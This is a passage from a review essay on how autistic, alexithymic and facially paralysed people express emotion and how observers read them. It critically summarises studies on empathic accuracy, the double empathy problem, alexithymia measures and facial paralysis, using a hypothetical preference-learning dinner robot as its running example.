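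In *Identifying and describing subtypes of spontaneous empathic facial expression production* (2022), Quinde-Zlibut, Munshi and colleagues suspected that such opposite extremes were cancelling out in earlier studies of intensity. They showed 27 autistic and 57 non-autistic adults 32 photographs of people in emotional situations, and asked how closely their own feelings matched those of the person pictured. Software scored how much the participants' faces moved, from 0 to 100. The researchers then divided each group in two by clustering people with similar scores.

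Both groups contained a small, highly expressive cluster, with 8 of the 27 autistic adults (30%) and 18 of the 57 non-autistic adults (32%). The 19 remaining autistic adults were more expressive than the 39 remaining non-autistic adults (p = 0.03), with median scores of 6.6 and 2.8 out of 100. Quinde-Zlibut and colleagues describe this as a subset of autistic adults with heightened expressions, but the expressions were heightened only by comparison, since a score of 6.6 indicates fairly little facial movement. The result also depends on how the clustering divided each group, because the comparison leaves out the most expressive people in both groups.

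More movement did not clearly provide more information. In these larger clusters, the software's ratings of how positive the faces looked did not differ significantly between pleasant and unpleasant pictures. That is hard to reconcile with the result of a cruder measure, which checked only whether each expression was on the right side of neutral and found a match about 99% of the time in both groups. Among the 19 autistic adults, those with more expressive faces tended to be worse at naming the emotions in the photographs. Quinde-Zlibut and colleagues suggest that some of the movement may have come from concentration or worry about a difficult task. A robot could similarly mistake concentration for displeasure when someone frowns while picking bones out of a fish.

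In a study of conversation, autistic boys showed the more familiar pattern of smiling less often than non-autistic boys. Zadok, Ben-Moshe and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Behavior and Behavioral Synchrony During Video Conversations*, had 23 autistic and 26 non-autistic boys aged 13 to 18 talk over Zoom with a friendly young woman working for the researchers. Partway through, she told them she was struggling with her studies. In a software analysis of their smiles, the difference between the groups was roughly 0.7 standard deviations (p = 0.02). The researchers made this comparison as a follow-up check to help explain why the autistic boys' smiles were less synchronized with their partner's.

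The software could not use 20% of the video frames from conversations with autistic boys, compared with 10% from the other participants. Zadok and colleagues suggest that the autistic boys may have looked away from the camera more, or that the software was worse at interpreting their faces. If a person turns away from the camera more often, it will record fewer of their smiles, even if they smile just as much.

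Smiles in conversation are also partly replies to the other person's smiles. Briot and colleagues describe a similar study of 20 autistic and 16 non-autistic children, in which the autistic children smiled less, and so did the strangers who talked to them. The autistic children may therefore have smiled less partly because of how the conversation was going. Their smiling in conversation is weak evidence of how often they would smile alone with a favourite book.

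Autistic people show emotion less often on average, but that average would mislead a robot about many of its users. Age, intellectual ability and the situation all seem to matter, and Trevisan and colleagues found that how much children expressed depended on their alexithymic traits and not their autistic ones. A robot might stop treating a missing smile as evidence of dislike because its user is autistic. But if that user smiles at almost everything they enjoy, their still face over the curry probably does mean that they dislike it, and the robot will keep serving it.

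## Judging autistic people's feelings from their filmed stories

The coders who watched autistic children play could say that an expression was hard to read, but they could not find out what the child was feeling. Adults can report their feelings, so researchers can compare those reports with observers' estimates. Empathic accuracy is how closely the two match.

### How the method works

A storyteller talks on camera about something that happened to them. They then watch the recording and move a slider to show how positive or negative they felt at each moment as they spoke. Observers watch the same recording and use the same slider to show how they think the storyteller felt. Each observer's score is the correlation between their ratings and the storyteller's. A score of 1 means the two sets of ratings rose and fell together, and 0 means they were unrelated. A negative score means the observer's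 ratings tended to fall when the storyteller's rose.

A correlation ignores the overall level of the ratings. Suppose a storyteller is miserable throughout and most miserable in the middle. An observer who thinks they are cheerful throughout, but a little less so in the middle, can still get a perfect correlation of 1. Some studies therefore add a second measure, in which the storyteller and observer each rate 12 emotions, such as anger and pride, from 0 to 8. Researchers add up the differences between their ratings and convert the total to a score out of 100. These scores overstate accuracy, because an observer who answers 4 to everything is never more than four points off and so always scores at least 50.

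The method gives observers much more information than a still image of a face. They hear the storyteller's voice and words and learn what happened, and the feelings are real. But this makes it hard to tell how much they learned from the face, since a storyteller who says "I was heartbroken" has largely told them the answer. The method also uses the storyteller's own ratings as the correct answers, which is doubtful for people who have trouble identifying their feelings.

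### Observers from the general population

Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024), in *Do you feel me?*, showed 81 adults ten clips of autistic and non-autistic narrators describing neutral events or events that had made them happy, sad, angry or afraid. The observers, who did not know that any of the narrators were autistic, rated how strong the narrator's emotion was from moment to moment and then named the emotion.

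Observers tracked the strength of happiness and sadness less accurately in autistic narrators than in non-autistic ones (0.78 versus 0.87 for happiness, 0.86 versus 0.91 for sadness). Accuracy did not differ significantly for anger, fear or the neutral stories. Observers named the emotions of both groups equally well, with about 65% correct overall. A preference learner needs to identify whether a feeling is good or bad before it needs to measure its strength, so the equal naming scores are reassuring, although observers could probably infer many of the emotions from the content of the stories.

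The gap is largest for happiness, as it was for posed expressions. But Cheang and colleagues filmed only two autistic and two non-autistic people. The ten clips include one autistic and one non-autistic narrator for each of five kinds of story, so the result for happiness compares one autistic person's happy story with one non-autistic person's. As in the small studies of posed expressions, a low p-value (here 0.003) is weak evidence that the result would hold for other autistic people.

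### The double empathy problem

Cheang and colleagues designed their study to test a theory that Damian Milton, an autistic researcher, proposed in 2012. Psychologists had long attributed autistic people's social difficulties to a deficit in understanding others. Milton argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, and he called this the double empathy problem. *Double Empathy* (Milton, Heasman and Sheppard, 2018) defines it as a "disjuncture in reciprocity" between two people with different dispositions, which widens the more differently they experience the social world. *The social self*, a review of communication between pairs of people, quotes a plainer definition by Milton and colleagues: "a breakdown in mutual understanding (that can happen between any two people)". In Milton's account, non-autistic people experience this as a breach of what they normally take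 for granted, while for autistic people it is common and often traumatic.

The theory therefore locates the problem in the relationship, not in either person. Each person reads the other's reactions using an expression model that suits people like themselves. *Communication in Autistic Adults* describes a finding that non-autistic pairs have better rapport when they look at each other more and make more small responses such as "mm-hm", while autistic pairs have better rapport when they do less of both. An observer who takes eye contact as a sign of enjoying a conversation could then be right about non-autistic pairs but wrong about autistic ones.

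Researchers have drawn two main predictions from the theory. Non-autistic people should read autistic people less well than they read one another, and autistic people should read other autistic people better than non-autistic people do. Testing the second prediction requires autistic observers, and Cheang and colleagues did not ask whether any of theirs were autistic. However, they found that observers with more autistic traits read autistic narrators no better than observers with fewer did.

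### Ten storytellers and 235 observers

Rum, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People*, tested both predictions with 141 autistic and 94 non-autistic observers. They filmed five autistic and five non-autistic storytellers, and each observer watched one of each. The table gives observers' average accuracy in tracking how positive or negative each storyteller felt.

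| Storyteller | All observers | Autistic observers | Non-autistic observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic A | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Autistic B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Autistic C | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Autistic D | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.22 |
| Autistic E | −0.49 | −0.43 | −0.55 |
| Non-autistic F | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Non-autistic G | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Non-autistic H | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
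| Non-autistic I | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Non-autistic J | 0.04 | 0.07 | −0.01 |

Autistic and non-autistic observers were about equally accurate overall. Observers' average accuracy was 0.20 when judging autistic storytellers and 0.42 when judging non-autistic ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.40). On the 12 emotions, observers averaged about 76 out of 100, with no significant difference between the groups of observers or storytellers.

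The gap between 0.20 and 0.42 would matter a great deal if it were typical of autistic people, but five storytellers per group are too few to tell whether it is. In Rum, Feldman and colleagues' statistical model, differences between storytellers within each group account for about 75% of the remaining variation in accuracy, and differences between observers for about 2%. The model's figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the gap of −0.37 to 0.83, so autistic people in general might be much harder to read than non-autistic people, or somewhat easier. Researchers would need about 50 storytellers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, and adding observers would hardly help. A low score could also mean that the story was hard to follow rather than that the person was hard to read.

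The two storytellers whom observers read best were both autistic, and so was storyteller E, whom they read worst. Observers tended to get E's feelings backwards. If the dinner robot read its user that way, it would do better to ignore the user's reactions.

Autistic observers did slightly better than non-autistic observers with autistic storytellers (by 0.08 on average) and no better with non-autistic storytellers. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Steigman (2026), in *When We Misread Autistic People*, a press release about the study, calls the effect modest. Nearly all of the advantage came from storytellers D and E. Autistic observers did not read either of them well, but they were less badly misled than non-autistic observers. The statistical model assumes that the advantage is the same for every autistic storyteller, which the table makes doubtful, so the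 p-value probably overstates the evidence that the advantage would recur with new storytellers.

### Guessing thoughts and learning preferences

Autistic observers had no advantage in guessing thoughts in *Inferring Thoughts by and of Individuals With and Without Autism* (2026). De Laet, Nijhof and Wiersema secretly filmed five pairs of adults, each with one autistic member, as they got to know each other and as they worked out the rules of a game. The pairs then watched the recordings and wrote down what they had been thinking. Fifty-five autistic and 51 non-autistic observers tried to guess 38 of these thoughts, and four raters scored how closely each guess matched.

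Non-autistic observers guessed the filmed people's thoughts more accurately than autistic observers did (p = 0.002), whether or not the person on film was autistic. Both groups found autistic people's thoughts harder to guess, by about 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, but their guesses about autistic people were not significantly less accurate. With only five autistic and five non-autistic people on film, this study is also weak evidence on whether autistic people are harder to read in general. It is better evidence about the observers, since each group had over 50.

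Observers guessed people's thoughts more accurately during the game, when the situation gave them more clues, than during the free conversation. Their scores were about 2.6 times as high for non-autistic people, but only 1.5 times as high for autistic people. De Laet and colleagues suggest that autistic people's thoughts may fit the situation less closely and so be harder to predict from it. If so, observers' habit of relying more on the situation than on the face will work less well with autistic people, even if the observers read every expression correctly.

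The same problem could affect guesses about what people like. In *Rethinking the double empathy problem*, researchers first surveyed the food and activity preferences of non-autistic adults and of autistic and non-autistic adolescents. Non-autistic adults and autistic adolescents then learned about the preferences of individual autistic and non-autistic adolescents. Both sets of learners were less accurate and learned less efficiently when the adolescent was autistic. The researchers conclude that this contradicts the double empathy problem, because it predicts that autistic learners would find autistic people easier to learn about.

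Autistic people's preferences also varied more from person to person, which offers a simple explanation. Knowing what most members of a group like is less useful for predicting what one member likes when their tastes differ widely. Even a learner with an accurate picture of autistic people's preferences would start with less certainty about any one of them and need more evidence. This would be true even if the learner was autistic and read every expression correctly.

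### A larger test of communication

The theory's best-known experimental support comes from a 2020 study modelled on the game "Telephone". Catherine Crompton and colleagues had 72 people pass a story along chains of autistic people, non-autistic people or an alternating mixture of both. The mixed chains lost details fastest, while the other two kinds did equally well.

In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 311 people at three universities. Each chain had up to six people, who passed on one fictional story and one factual passage. This time the mixed chains did no worse than the others. The results for the fictional story were about eight times as likely under a model that ignored the type of chain as under one that included it, and those for the factual passage were 125 times as likely.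 The only hint of a difference, which nobody had predicted, was that autistic chains lost fictional details slightly faster than non-autistic ones (p = 0.042).

Crompton and colleagues suggest that the change may be due to their more varied participants, whose differences in age, gender and ethnicity could have hidden an effect of autism. That is possible, but an effect that disappears in a more varied group would not help much to predict everyday misunderstandings. The experiment is also indirect evidence about how well people read emotional reactions, because people can repeat a story accurately without noticing how the teller feels.

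### The critique and the reply

In *The double empathy problem* (2024), Livingston and colleagues argue that double empathy theory has a weak "derivation chain", the series of steps from a concept to a prediction to a measurement. They argue that its supporters have never defined double empathy clearly and confuse it with other ideas, so it is hard to tell which results would count for or against it. They warn against applying the theory in practice, for example in clinics, until this improves.

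The Conversation's *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?* summarises criticisms of double empathy research for general readers. The critics say that many studies measure whether people understand what others think rather than whether they share what others feel. Other studies rely on people's own impressions of how well an interaction went. The critics also see no reliable evidence for claims that doctors are generally unable to understand patients with social difficulties.

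*In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) replies that the critics apply a double standard. An earlier review by Bollen found 31 different conceptions of empathy in autism research, so the foundation of studies that blame a deficit in autistic people is just as unclear. Many of those studies also judge empathy by non-autistic behaviour, such as making eye contact, and so may measure autism instead. Bollen and van Grunsven give more weight than the critics to autistic people's own accounts of understanding one another easily. They also argue on ethical grounds that the idea of an empathy deficit has dehumanised autistic people and encouraged harmful treatments.

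The charge of a double standard is fair, but it shows only that the rival theory is also weak. The ethical argument gives researchers good reason to drop the claim that autistic people lack empathy, but it has no bearing on whether autistic observers read autistic faces better. The critics' complaint about definitions also has less force here, because empathic accuracy measures one specific skill, judging what another person feels, and a preference learner needs that skill.

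Bollen and van Grunsven also explain why autistic people might fail to understand one another in experiments. Autistic people grow up surrounded by non-autistic people, and may hide their natural expressions (known as masking) or adopt non-autistic ones, even with other autistic people. This is plausible, but if success between autistic people supports the theory and masking explains every failure, no result can count against the theory. Researchers could test the explanation by measuring masking, as Crompton and colleagues recommend, and checking whether autistic observers are better than non-autistic observers at understanding autistic people who mask little.

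The prediction that non-autistic people misread autistic people has some support, and Bollen and van Grunsven note that even the critics accept it. But the evidence on filmed feelings comes from very few storytellers, and in the largest set of studies of posed expressions, people recognised autistic people's expressions better than non-autistic people's. The prediction that autistic people read one another better has not been supported. Brewer and colleagues' autistic judges had no clear advantage, and neither did the autistic observers and learners in the later studies. Autistic people consistently report finding one another easier to understand, but in most of those studies they knew who was autistic, and feeling at ease with someone is different from reading them accurately. Hiring autistic people to label recordings may be worthwhile for other reasons, but these results give little reason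 to expect it to make software much better at reading autistic users.

### Does it help to know that someone is autistic?

Knowing about a diagnosis could make observers more accurate, or it could make them more sympathetic without improving their accuracy. In the study with ten storytellers, non-autistic observers reported feeling considerably more empathy than autistic observers did (by 0.67 standard deviations) but were no more accurate.

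Rum, Genzer and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person*, tested this with a film of a 35-year-old autistic man. He talks for under two minutes about a relationship that ended and his fear that he may never have another. He recorded two introductions, which differed only in whether he mentioned being autistic, and the researchers randomly assigned non-autistic observers to one or the other. The observers were 99 students of the humanities and social sciences, 96 students of science and related subjects, and 76 working adults. In each cell below, the first number is for observers who heard him say he was autistic and the second is for those who did not.

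| Measure | Humanities and social science students | Science students | Working adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 12 emotions (0 to 100) | 60.0 / 57.8 | 61.4 / 58.4 | 61.7 / 56.0 |
| Accuracy from moment to moment (correlation) | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.57 |
| Empathy felt (0 to 8) | 6.9 / 6.3 | 6.4 / 5.8 | 6.8 / 5.9 |
| Wish to work with him (0 to 8) | not asked | 5.0 / 3.5 | 5.0 / 3.4 |

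Observers who knew about the diagnosis did better on every measure in every group. Several of the differences were not significant on their own, but when the researchers combined the two groups of students, those who knew were significantly more accurate about both the 12 emotions (p = 0.004) and moment-to-moment changes in feeling (p = 0.038). Sympathy alone doesn't easily explain this, because wanting to appear kind would not help an observer judge when the man felt better or worse.

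Rum, Genzer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that observers stopped puzzling over the storyteller's unusual expressions and concentrated on his words. But the diagnosis may also have changed what his words meant. A man's fear that he will never have another relationship may sound like ordinary sadness after a break-up until he says he is autistic and the listener realises he might have particular reasons for it. Observers would then have learned about his situation without getting better at reading his face. The experiment used only one storyteller and one story, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. It would help to film several autistic people telling stories unrelated to autism, and to have them disclose some other personal fact for comparison.

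There is more evidence for the gain in sympathy than for the gain in accuracy. In the larger "Telephone" experiment, Crompton and colleagues told about two-thirds of participants whether the others in their chain were autistic. Those who were told reported somewhat better rapport than the rest but passed on no more information.

If Rum, Genzer and colleagues' preferred explanation is correct, a diagnosis helped because it led people to rely less on expressions and more on words. The dinner robot could make the same change when its user says they are autistic, but only if it has words to rely on. If it only watches them eat, the diagnosis is a reason to be less certain about what their face means, but it doesn't indicate whether they like the curry.

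## Alexithymia: muted reactions and uncertain self-report

If the dinner robot can't read its user's face after serving the curry, it can ask how they feel about the dish. For most people, the answer would be better evidence than a smile. But someone with alexithymia may not know how they feel or may be unable to put it into words. Several studies have also found that people with more alexithymic traits have less expressive faces, so the robot could lose both kinds of evidence.

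### Self-report about a problem with self-report

On the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, people rate their agreement with 20 statements from 1 to 5, so totals range from 20 to 100. One statement is "I am often confused about what emotion I am feeling", and another concerns trouble putting feelings about other people into words. Hickman, Keating and colleagues (2021), in *Skin Conductance as an Index of Alexithymic Traits in the General Population*, point out that this is awkward because people have to reflect on their feelings to report that they are bad at doing so.

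The difficulty is less serious than it sounds, because people can know that they are often confused about their feelings even when they can't resolve the confusion. Luminet and Nielson (2024) also report in their review, *Alexithymia*, that the scale agrees well with a clinician's structured interview. But the scale will miss people who wrongly believe that they understand their feelings.

The scale has three parts, which measure difficulty identifying feelings, difficulty describing them, and a habit of attending to outside events instead of inner experience. Two people with the same total can have very different problems. Someone who only has trouble describing feelings may know that they loved the curry and could point to it on a menu, while someone who has trouble identifying feelings may be unsure whether they loved it.

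Researchers often ask parents about children's alexithymia. In the Children's Alexithymia Measure, parents rate 14 statements from 0 to 3, including one about whether the child says "I don't know" when asked why they are upset. Trevisan and colleagues cite a study in which parents' ratings on this measure were unrelated to the children's own answers on another alexithymia questionnaire. Parents and children may have drawn on different information, or the two questionnaires may measure different things.

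### Children's faces during a 12-minute video

Trevisan and colleagues used the parents' version to test whether alexithymia or autism better predicts how expressive children's faces are. They invited 17 autistic and 17 non-autistic children, aged 7 to 13, to day camps at a university. Each child watched a 712-second video on a laptop while its webcam secretly filmed their face. The video consisted of ten clips from children's films, documentaries and home videos, including one in which the ogre Shrek brushes his teeth with the insides of a worm.

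A program called FACET estimated the odds that each frame showed joy, surprise, sadness, disgust, contempt, anger or fear. The researchers counted an emotion as present when the odds were at least 3.16 to 1, and calculated how much of the video each child spent showing it. They grouped every emotion except joy as negative, and combined the positive, negative and neutral scores into a measure of overall expressiveness. The table shows how these measures correlated with the children's traits.

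| Measure | Alexithymic traits | Autistic traits |
|---|---|---|
| Negative expressions | −0.37 | 0.01 |
| Joy | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| Neutral face | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Overall expressiveness | −0.49 | −0.12 |

Autistic traits were associated only with a neutral face, and that correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.04 after adjustment for alexithymia. Age, sex and two intelligence tests explained 7.8% of the variation in overall expressiveness between children. Adding autistic traits explained another 0.7%, and then adding alexithymic traits explained a further 34.6% (p < 0.001). Adding alexithymic traits before autistic ones made little difference, with alexithymic traits explaining 31.6% and autistic traits 3.7%.

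These percentages are probably too high, because a model with six predictors and 33 children will fit some of the noise. A standard correction reduces the variation explained by all six predictors from 43.2% to 30.0%. Without adjustment for other traits, alexithymia's correlation of −0.49 corresponds to about 24% of the variation, which is still a lot for one questionnaire.

That questionnaire may itself produce part of the association. It is meant to screen for difficulties with emotional expression, and one of the statements parents rate is that the child's verbal and non-verbal expressions of feeling do not match. Parents of a child with a still face may give high ratings because of the face, without knowing how well the child understands their own feelings.

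The software is another weakness. Trevisan and colleagues say that FACET still needed extensive validation, although an earlier program it was based on had performed well on standard pictures. FACET detected negative expressions for 48% of the video in non-autistic children and 60% in autistic children, but joy for only 11% and 8%, respectively. These results are strange because the clips were chosen to entertain children. Counting surprise as negative may explain some of the difference, but the software may also have misclassified concentration as displeasure.

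The weak correlation with joy is the most relevant result for a robot that looks for smiles. The correlation was not statistically significant, but with 34 children its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.45 to 0.22. Alexithymia might therefore have no effect on smiling, or might reduce it about as much as it appeared to reduce negative expressions. If it mainly reduces negative expressions, the robot's most likely mistake is to overlook dislike, for example by continuing to serve stew to a user who hates it but doesn't grimace.

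The study also did not measure what the children felt, so some of those with still faces may simply have been bored.

### The alexithymia hypothesis

In 2013 Geoffrey Bird and Richard Cook proposed that alexithymia, not autism itself, explains why some autistic people have difficulties with emotion, an idea that became known as the alexithymia hypothesis. It would account for the inconsistent results of autism research, because the proportion of participants with alexithymia varies from study to study. In the research that inspired the hypothesis, autistic and non-autistic people with similar levels of alexithymia recognised emotions equally well, and their brains responded similarly to the sight of someone in pain.

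If the hypothesis holds for faces, people with more alexithymic traits should express emotion differently whether or not they are autistic, and differences between autistic and non-autistic people should disappear after adjustment for alexithymia. Trevisan and colleagues' regressions fit both predictions. Their direct comparison of the groups is less clear, because the autistic children scored about one standard deviation higher on alexithymia and had neutral faces more often, but did not differ significantly in joy or negative expressions. That lack of significant differences is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. If the correlation of −0.49 is right, the gap in alexithymia should make the autistic children a little under half a standard deviation less expressive overall, and a study with 17 children in each group would detect such a difference only about one time in four.

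The motion-capture study of posed expressions supports the first prediction but not the second. Keating and colleagues found that people with more alexithymic traits raised the corners of their mouths more when they spoke angrily (F = 8.30 on the left and 8.97 on the right) and turned them down more when they spoke happily (F = 5.35 and 5.91). Their angry and happy faces were therefore more alike. In an analysis the researchers added after seeing these results, alexithymia, but not autistic traits, helped predict how different a person's two expressions were. This finding needs repeating with new participants. Alexithymia cannot explain every difference in how autistic people pose emotions, because autistic participants still had smaller smiles and lowered their brows less after the researchers adjusted for alexithymia.

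The two studies may be compatible. Trevisan and colleagues measured how much children's faces reacted spontaneously, while Keating and colleagues measured the shape of expressions that adults made deliberately. Alexithymia could affect how much emotion people show, and autism could affect which muscles they use to show it. Nobody has tested this by recording both spontaneous and deliberate expressions in the same people.

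Results are also mixed for recognising other people's emotions, where the hypothesis has the most support. Kinnaird and colleagues cite studies in which alexithymia, rather than autism, predicted difficulty recognising emotion in faces, voices and music. But *No association between alexithymia and emotion recognition or theory of mind*, a study of adolescents that relied on parents' reports, found that autistic traits predicted these difficulties and alexithymia did not account for them.

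Less distinct expressions may mislead a robot more than muted ones, because it could take a hint of a frown in a pleased user's smile as a sign of dislike. Keating and colleagues did not test whether observers confuse these expressions.

### Why would alexithymia affect the face?

Earlier research on adults without autism, which Trevisan and colleagues summarise, mostly found the same association. Wagner and Lee (2008) asked people to describe good and bad past experiences. Trained raters found both positive and negative expressions less noticeable in people with more alexithymic traits. Rasting and colleagues (2005) analysed the faces of patients talking to a therapist and found that those with more alexithymia showed less negative emotion but no less positive emotion.

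This difference matters for two competing explanations. According to the "conflict hypothesis", people develop alexithymia as a defence against distressing feelings, and suppress their expressions to keep those feelings at a distance and avoid arguments. They need no such defence against pleasant feelings, so their smiles should be unaffected. The other explanation involves interoception, the sense of what is happening inside one's body. Someone who barely notices a racing heart or a tight stomach may have a poor sense of what they are feeling, and so express it less clearly. This should affect how they express pleasant feelings too.

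Rasting and colleagues' results favour the defence explanation, while Wagner and Lee's better fit poor interoception. Trevisan and colleagues interpret their results as support for defence, but their uncertain correlation with joy does not distinguish between the two explanations. Reduced facial movement could also contribute to alexithymia, because moving the face may help people notice and identify what they feel.

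An experiment on mimicry, the automatic copying of other people's expressions, offers some further support for the defence explanation. In *Alexithymia and Facial Mimicry in Response to Infant and Adult Affect-Expressive Faces*, Nordmann, Schäfer and colleagues (2021) showed videos of emotional faces to 38 people with high alexithymia scores and 38 with low ones, and measured electrical activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning. The high scorers' muscles responded less than the low scorers' to adults' faces, but not to children's. This suggests that high scorers' faces can react normally, depending on the situation. Nordmann and colleagues reason that children's faces overcome a habit of avoiding emotion. But copying a face is different from reacting to food, and only nine of the 38 high scorers passed the usual clinical threshold for alexithymia.

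The evidence on interoception is hard to interpret because researchers disagree about how to measure it. Van Bael, Scarfo and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationship between subjective interoception*, pooled 32 studies and found that interoception's association with alexithymia depended on which questionnaire the studies used. Luminet and Nielson think doubts about the measures are too serious for firm conclusions.

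### Comparing reports, faces and bodies

To find out whether people with alexithymia feel less or only show less, researchers need to measure feelings, expressions and bodily arousal in the same people. The three measures don't match perfectly in anyone. *Physiological and communicative emotional disconcordance in children on the autism spectrum* cites correlations as high as 0.74 between expression and reported feeling in people without autism, but only moderate ones between expression and bodily arousal. According to Luminet and Nielson, the few studies that measured all three found that they tended to rise together in people with low alexithymia but not in those with high alexithymia.

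Results differ between experiments on which measure of emotion fails to match the others. Peasley-Miklus, Panayiotou and Vrana (2016), in *Alexithymia predicts arousal-based processing deficits and discordance between emotion response systems*, asked 86 people with very high or very low alexithymia scores to imagine frightening, joyful, infuriating and neutral scenes. Alexithymia was largely unrelated to facial muscle activity or to how pleasant people rated the scenes. It was associated with a lower heart rate during frightening scenes, and with a weaker match between people's reports and their bodily responses.

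For *Decoupling between physiological, self-reported, and expressed emotional responses in alexithymia* (2013), Eastabrook, Lanteigne and Hollenstein had 106 young people give a three-minute speech without preparation. The 51 with alexithymia reported more self-consciousness than the others and visibly showed more of it, although their bodies reacted about as much as the others' did. An observer who expected muted reactions from people with alexithymia would have underestimated how uncomfortable they were.

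Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly, has also given inconsistent results. In *Emotion response disconcordance among trauma-exposed adults* (2023), Putica, O'Donnell and colleagues played each of 74 people a recorded account of their own traumatic experience. Those with high alexithymia reported much more distress than the rest, but their reports had almost no relation to their skin conductance, and strong distress tended to accompany a weak skin response. The main test appears to include just over half the participants.

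In a study where half the participants were autistic, Gaigg and colleagues found that a poorer match between skin conductance and reported arousal predicted alexithymia. Hickman and colleagues later used the same method, showing 60 emotional pictures to 35 people from the general population. People with more alexithymic traits had higher skin conductance, but the match between skin conductance and reported arousal did not predict alexithymia. The match was close to zero for nearly everyone, with an average correlation of 0.05, so it could hardly have been much poorer in people with more alexithymic traits.

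These experiments give little support to the idea that people with alexithymia feel nothing, since they often report strong distress, sometimes more than other people do. The evidence that their faces show less emotion is mixed, and any difference may depend on whether they are watching a film, talking to a therapist or giving a speech. A designer therefore cannot correct for alexithymia just by having the robot treat every expression as a fainter version of the usual one.

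### When the robot asks how someone feels

When someone's face is paralysed, an observer can usually ask how they feel and trust the answer. Alexithymia makes such answers less reliable, and this may be most true for the people whose faces show least. In Trevisan and colleagues' study, the children with the stillest faces tended to have more trouble talking about their feelings, according to their parents.

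The user's answer may also depend on their facial expression. *Alexithymia in autism* describes research in which, when asked how they knew when they were happy, some autistic people mentioned things anyone could observe, such as "because I am laughing". If the robot's user judges their enjoyment partly by whether they are smiling, their answer will repeat some of the evidence from their face. A robot that treats the still face and the lukewarm answer as independent will count that evidence twice and become too confident that its user dislikes the curry.

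However, people with alexithymia may be able to tell whether a feeling is good or bad even when they can't name it. Luminet and Nielson explain that people who have trouble identifying feelings may not know whether they are angry, afraid or anxious, but do experience general distress. Peasley-Miklus and colleagues' participants could likewise rate how pleasant a scene was, whatever their level of alexithymia. A preference learner may therefore do better to ask "Was that good or bad?" than "What did you feel?"

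### Does alexithymia impair choice?

"Which do you want?" may be easier still, because a person can answer by pointing. Luminet and Nielson describe theories in which people first judge roughly how good or bad an event is, then connect that judgment with words and memories. If alexithymia mainly disrupts the second step, people could choose a curry without being able to say how it makes them feel. But the review also cites evidence that people with alexithymia judge pleasant events as less pleasant, and unpleasant events as less unpleasant, than others do. That would make their preferences weaker as well as harder to describe.

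One experiment came close to separating the two questions. Keating, Kraaijkamp and Cook (2026), in *The Conceptualization, Experience, and Recognition of Emotion in Autism*, repeatedly showed 58 autistic and 59 non-autistic adults sets of three pictures and asked which made them feel most angry, happy or sad. Participants only had to click on a picture. Choosing picture A over B and B over C, but then C over A, counted as inconsistent. Neither alexithymia nor autism predicted how consistent people's choices were.

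This is encouraging, but people could have been consistent without consulting their feelings, for example by always choosing the most violent picture as the one that made them angriest. The analysis also adjusted for how well people understood emotion words. If alexithymia affects consistency through that understanding, the adjustment would have hidden that effect.

Alexithymia seems to affect decisions when people have to learn from experience what is good for them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Selective impairment of decision making under ambiguity in alexithymia*, gave two gambling games to 42 people with high alexithymia scores and 44 with low ones. In a card game, players had to learn from wins and losses which decks paid best. In a dice game, they knew the odds. The high scorers made worse decisions than the low scorers only in the card game, where the odds were unknown.

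Starita and di Pellegrino (2018), in *Alexithymia and the Reduced Ability to Represent the Value*, found a similar problem in a task where some options paid off more often than others. People with high alexithymia took longer to learn which option was better when the payoff rates were close. They also took longer to avoid the worst option when it appeared in new combinations. In *Emotional and Decisional Profiles in Individuals With Gambling Disorder*, people with more alexithymia were less sensitive to gains (a correlation of −0.54) and losses (−0.36) when they made deliberate choices. But sensitivity to gains was about as strongly associated with gambling severity, so alexithymia may not have been the cause.

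These tasks involved points, money or unfamiliar symbols. Choosing between two familiar dishes is probably easier. Someone who has eaten both the stew and the curry many times has had many chances to learn which they prefer, even if they learn slowly. After a single taste of each, the same person may not have a settled preference, so the robot should offer the choice again after a few more meals.

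## Facial paralysis: how observers judge people whose faces move little

Someone with Moebius syndrome can use words, voice and gestures to show the dinner robot how much they like the curry. Whether this works depends partly on the observer, who may hear the enthusiasm but still be influenced by how little the face moves. Kathleen Bogart, a psychologist who has Moebius syndrome, has done much of the research on how observers react.

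### Happy and sad stories, seen and heard

In 2014 Bogart, Linda Tickle-Degnen and Nalini Ambady published an experiment on how people judge someone whose face is still but whose voice and body are expressive. According to Oregon State University, where Bogart works, about 120 people without facial paralysis watched or listened to people with mild or severe facial paralysis recounting happy or sad experiences, then rated the speakers' emotions. Some observers saw only the face, some saw the face and body, some only heard the voice, and others had different combinations of these.

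Observers rated people with severe paralysis as less happy than people with mild paralysis, whichever channels they saw or heard. They also rated them as less sad, which suggests that they underestimated both emotions rather than simply assuming that people with severe paralysis were miserable. The people with severe paralysis seem to have felt more emotion than those with mild paralysis, which surprised the researchers. A robot that made the same mistake as the observers would underestimate both how much its user likes the curry and how much they dislike the stew.

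The difference also appeared when observers only heard the speakers, so the sight of a still face cannot explain all of it. Paralysed lips can make speech less clear, and a smile changes how a voice sounds. The mild and severe paralysis groups also contained different people telling different stories, so one group may have sounded less emotional for reasons unrelated to their faces.

In *Association of Facial Paralysis With Perceptions of Personality and Physical Traits*, Parsa, Hancock and colleagues (2020) edited photographs of 20 patients to remove the signs of paralysis. 122 people rated the patients as less likeable and less trustworthy in the unedited versions. Only the signs of paralysis differed between versions, so they must have caused the lower ratings. But photographs leave out the voice and gestures that might have corrected the impression, and likeability ratings don't measure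 how happy the patients seemed.

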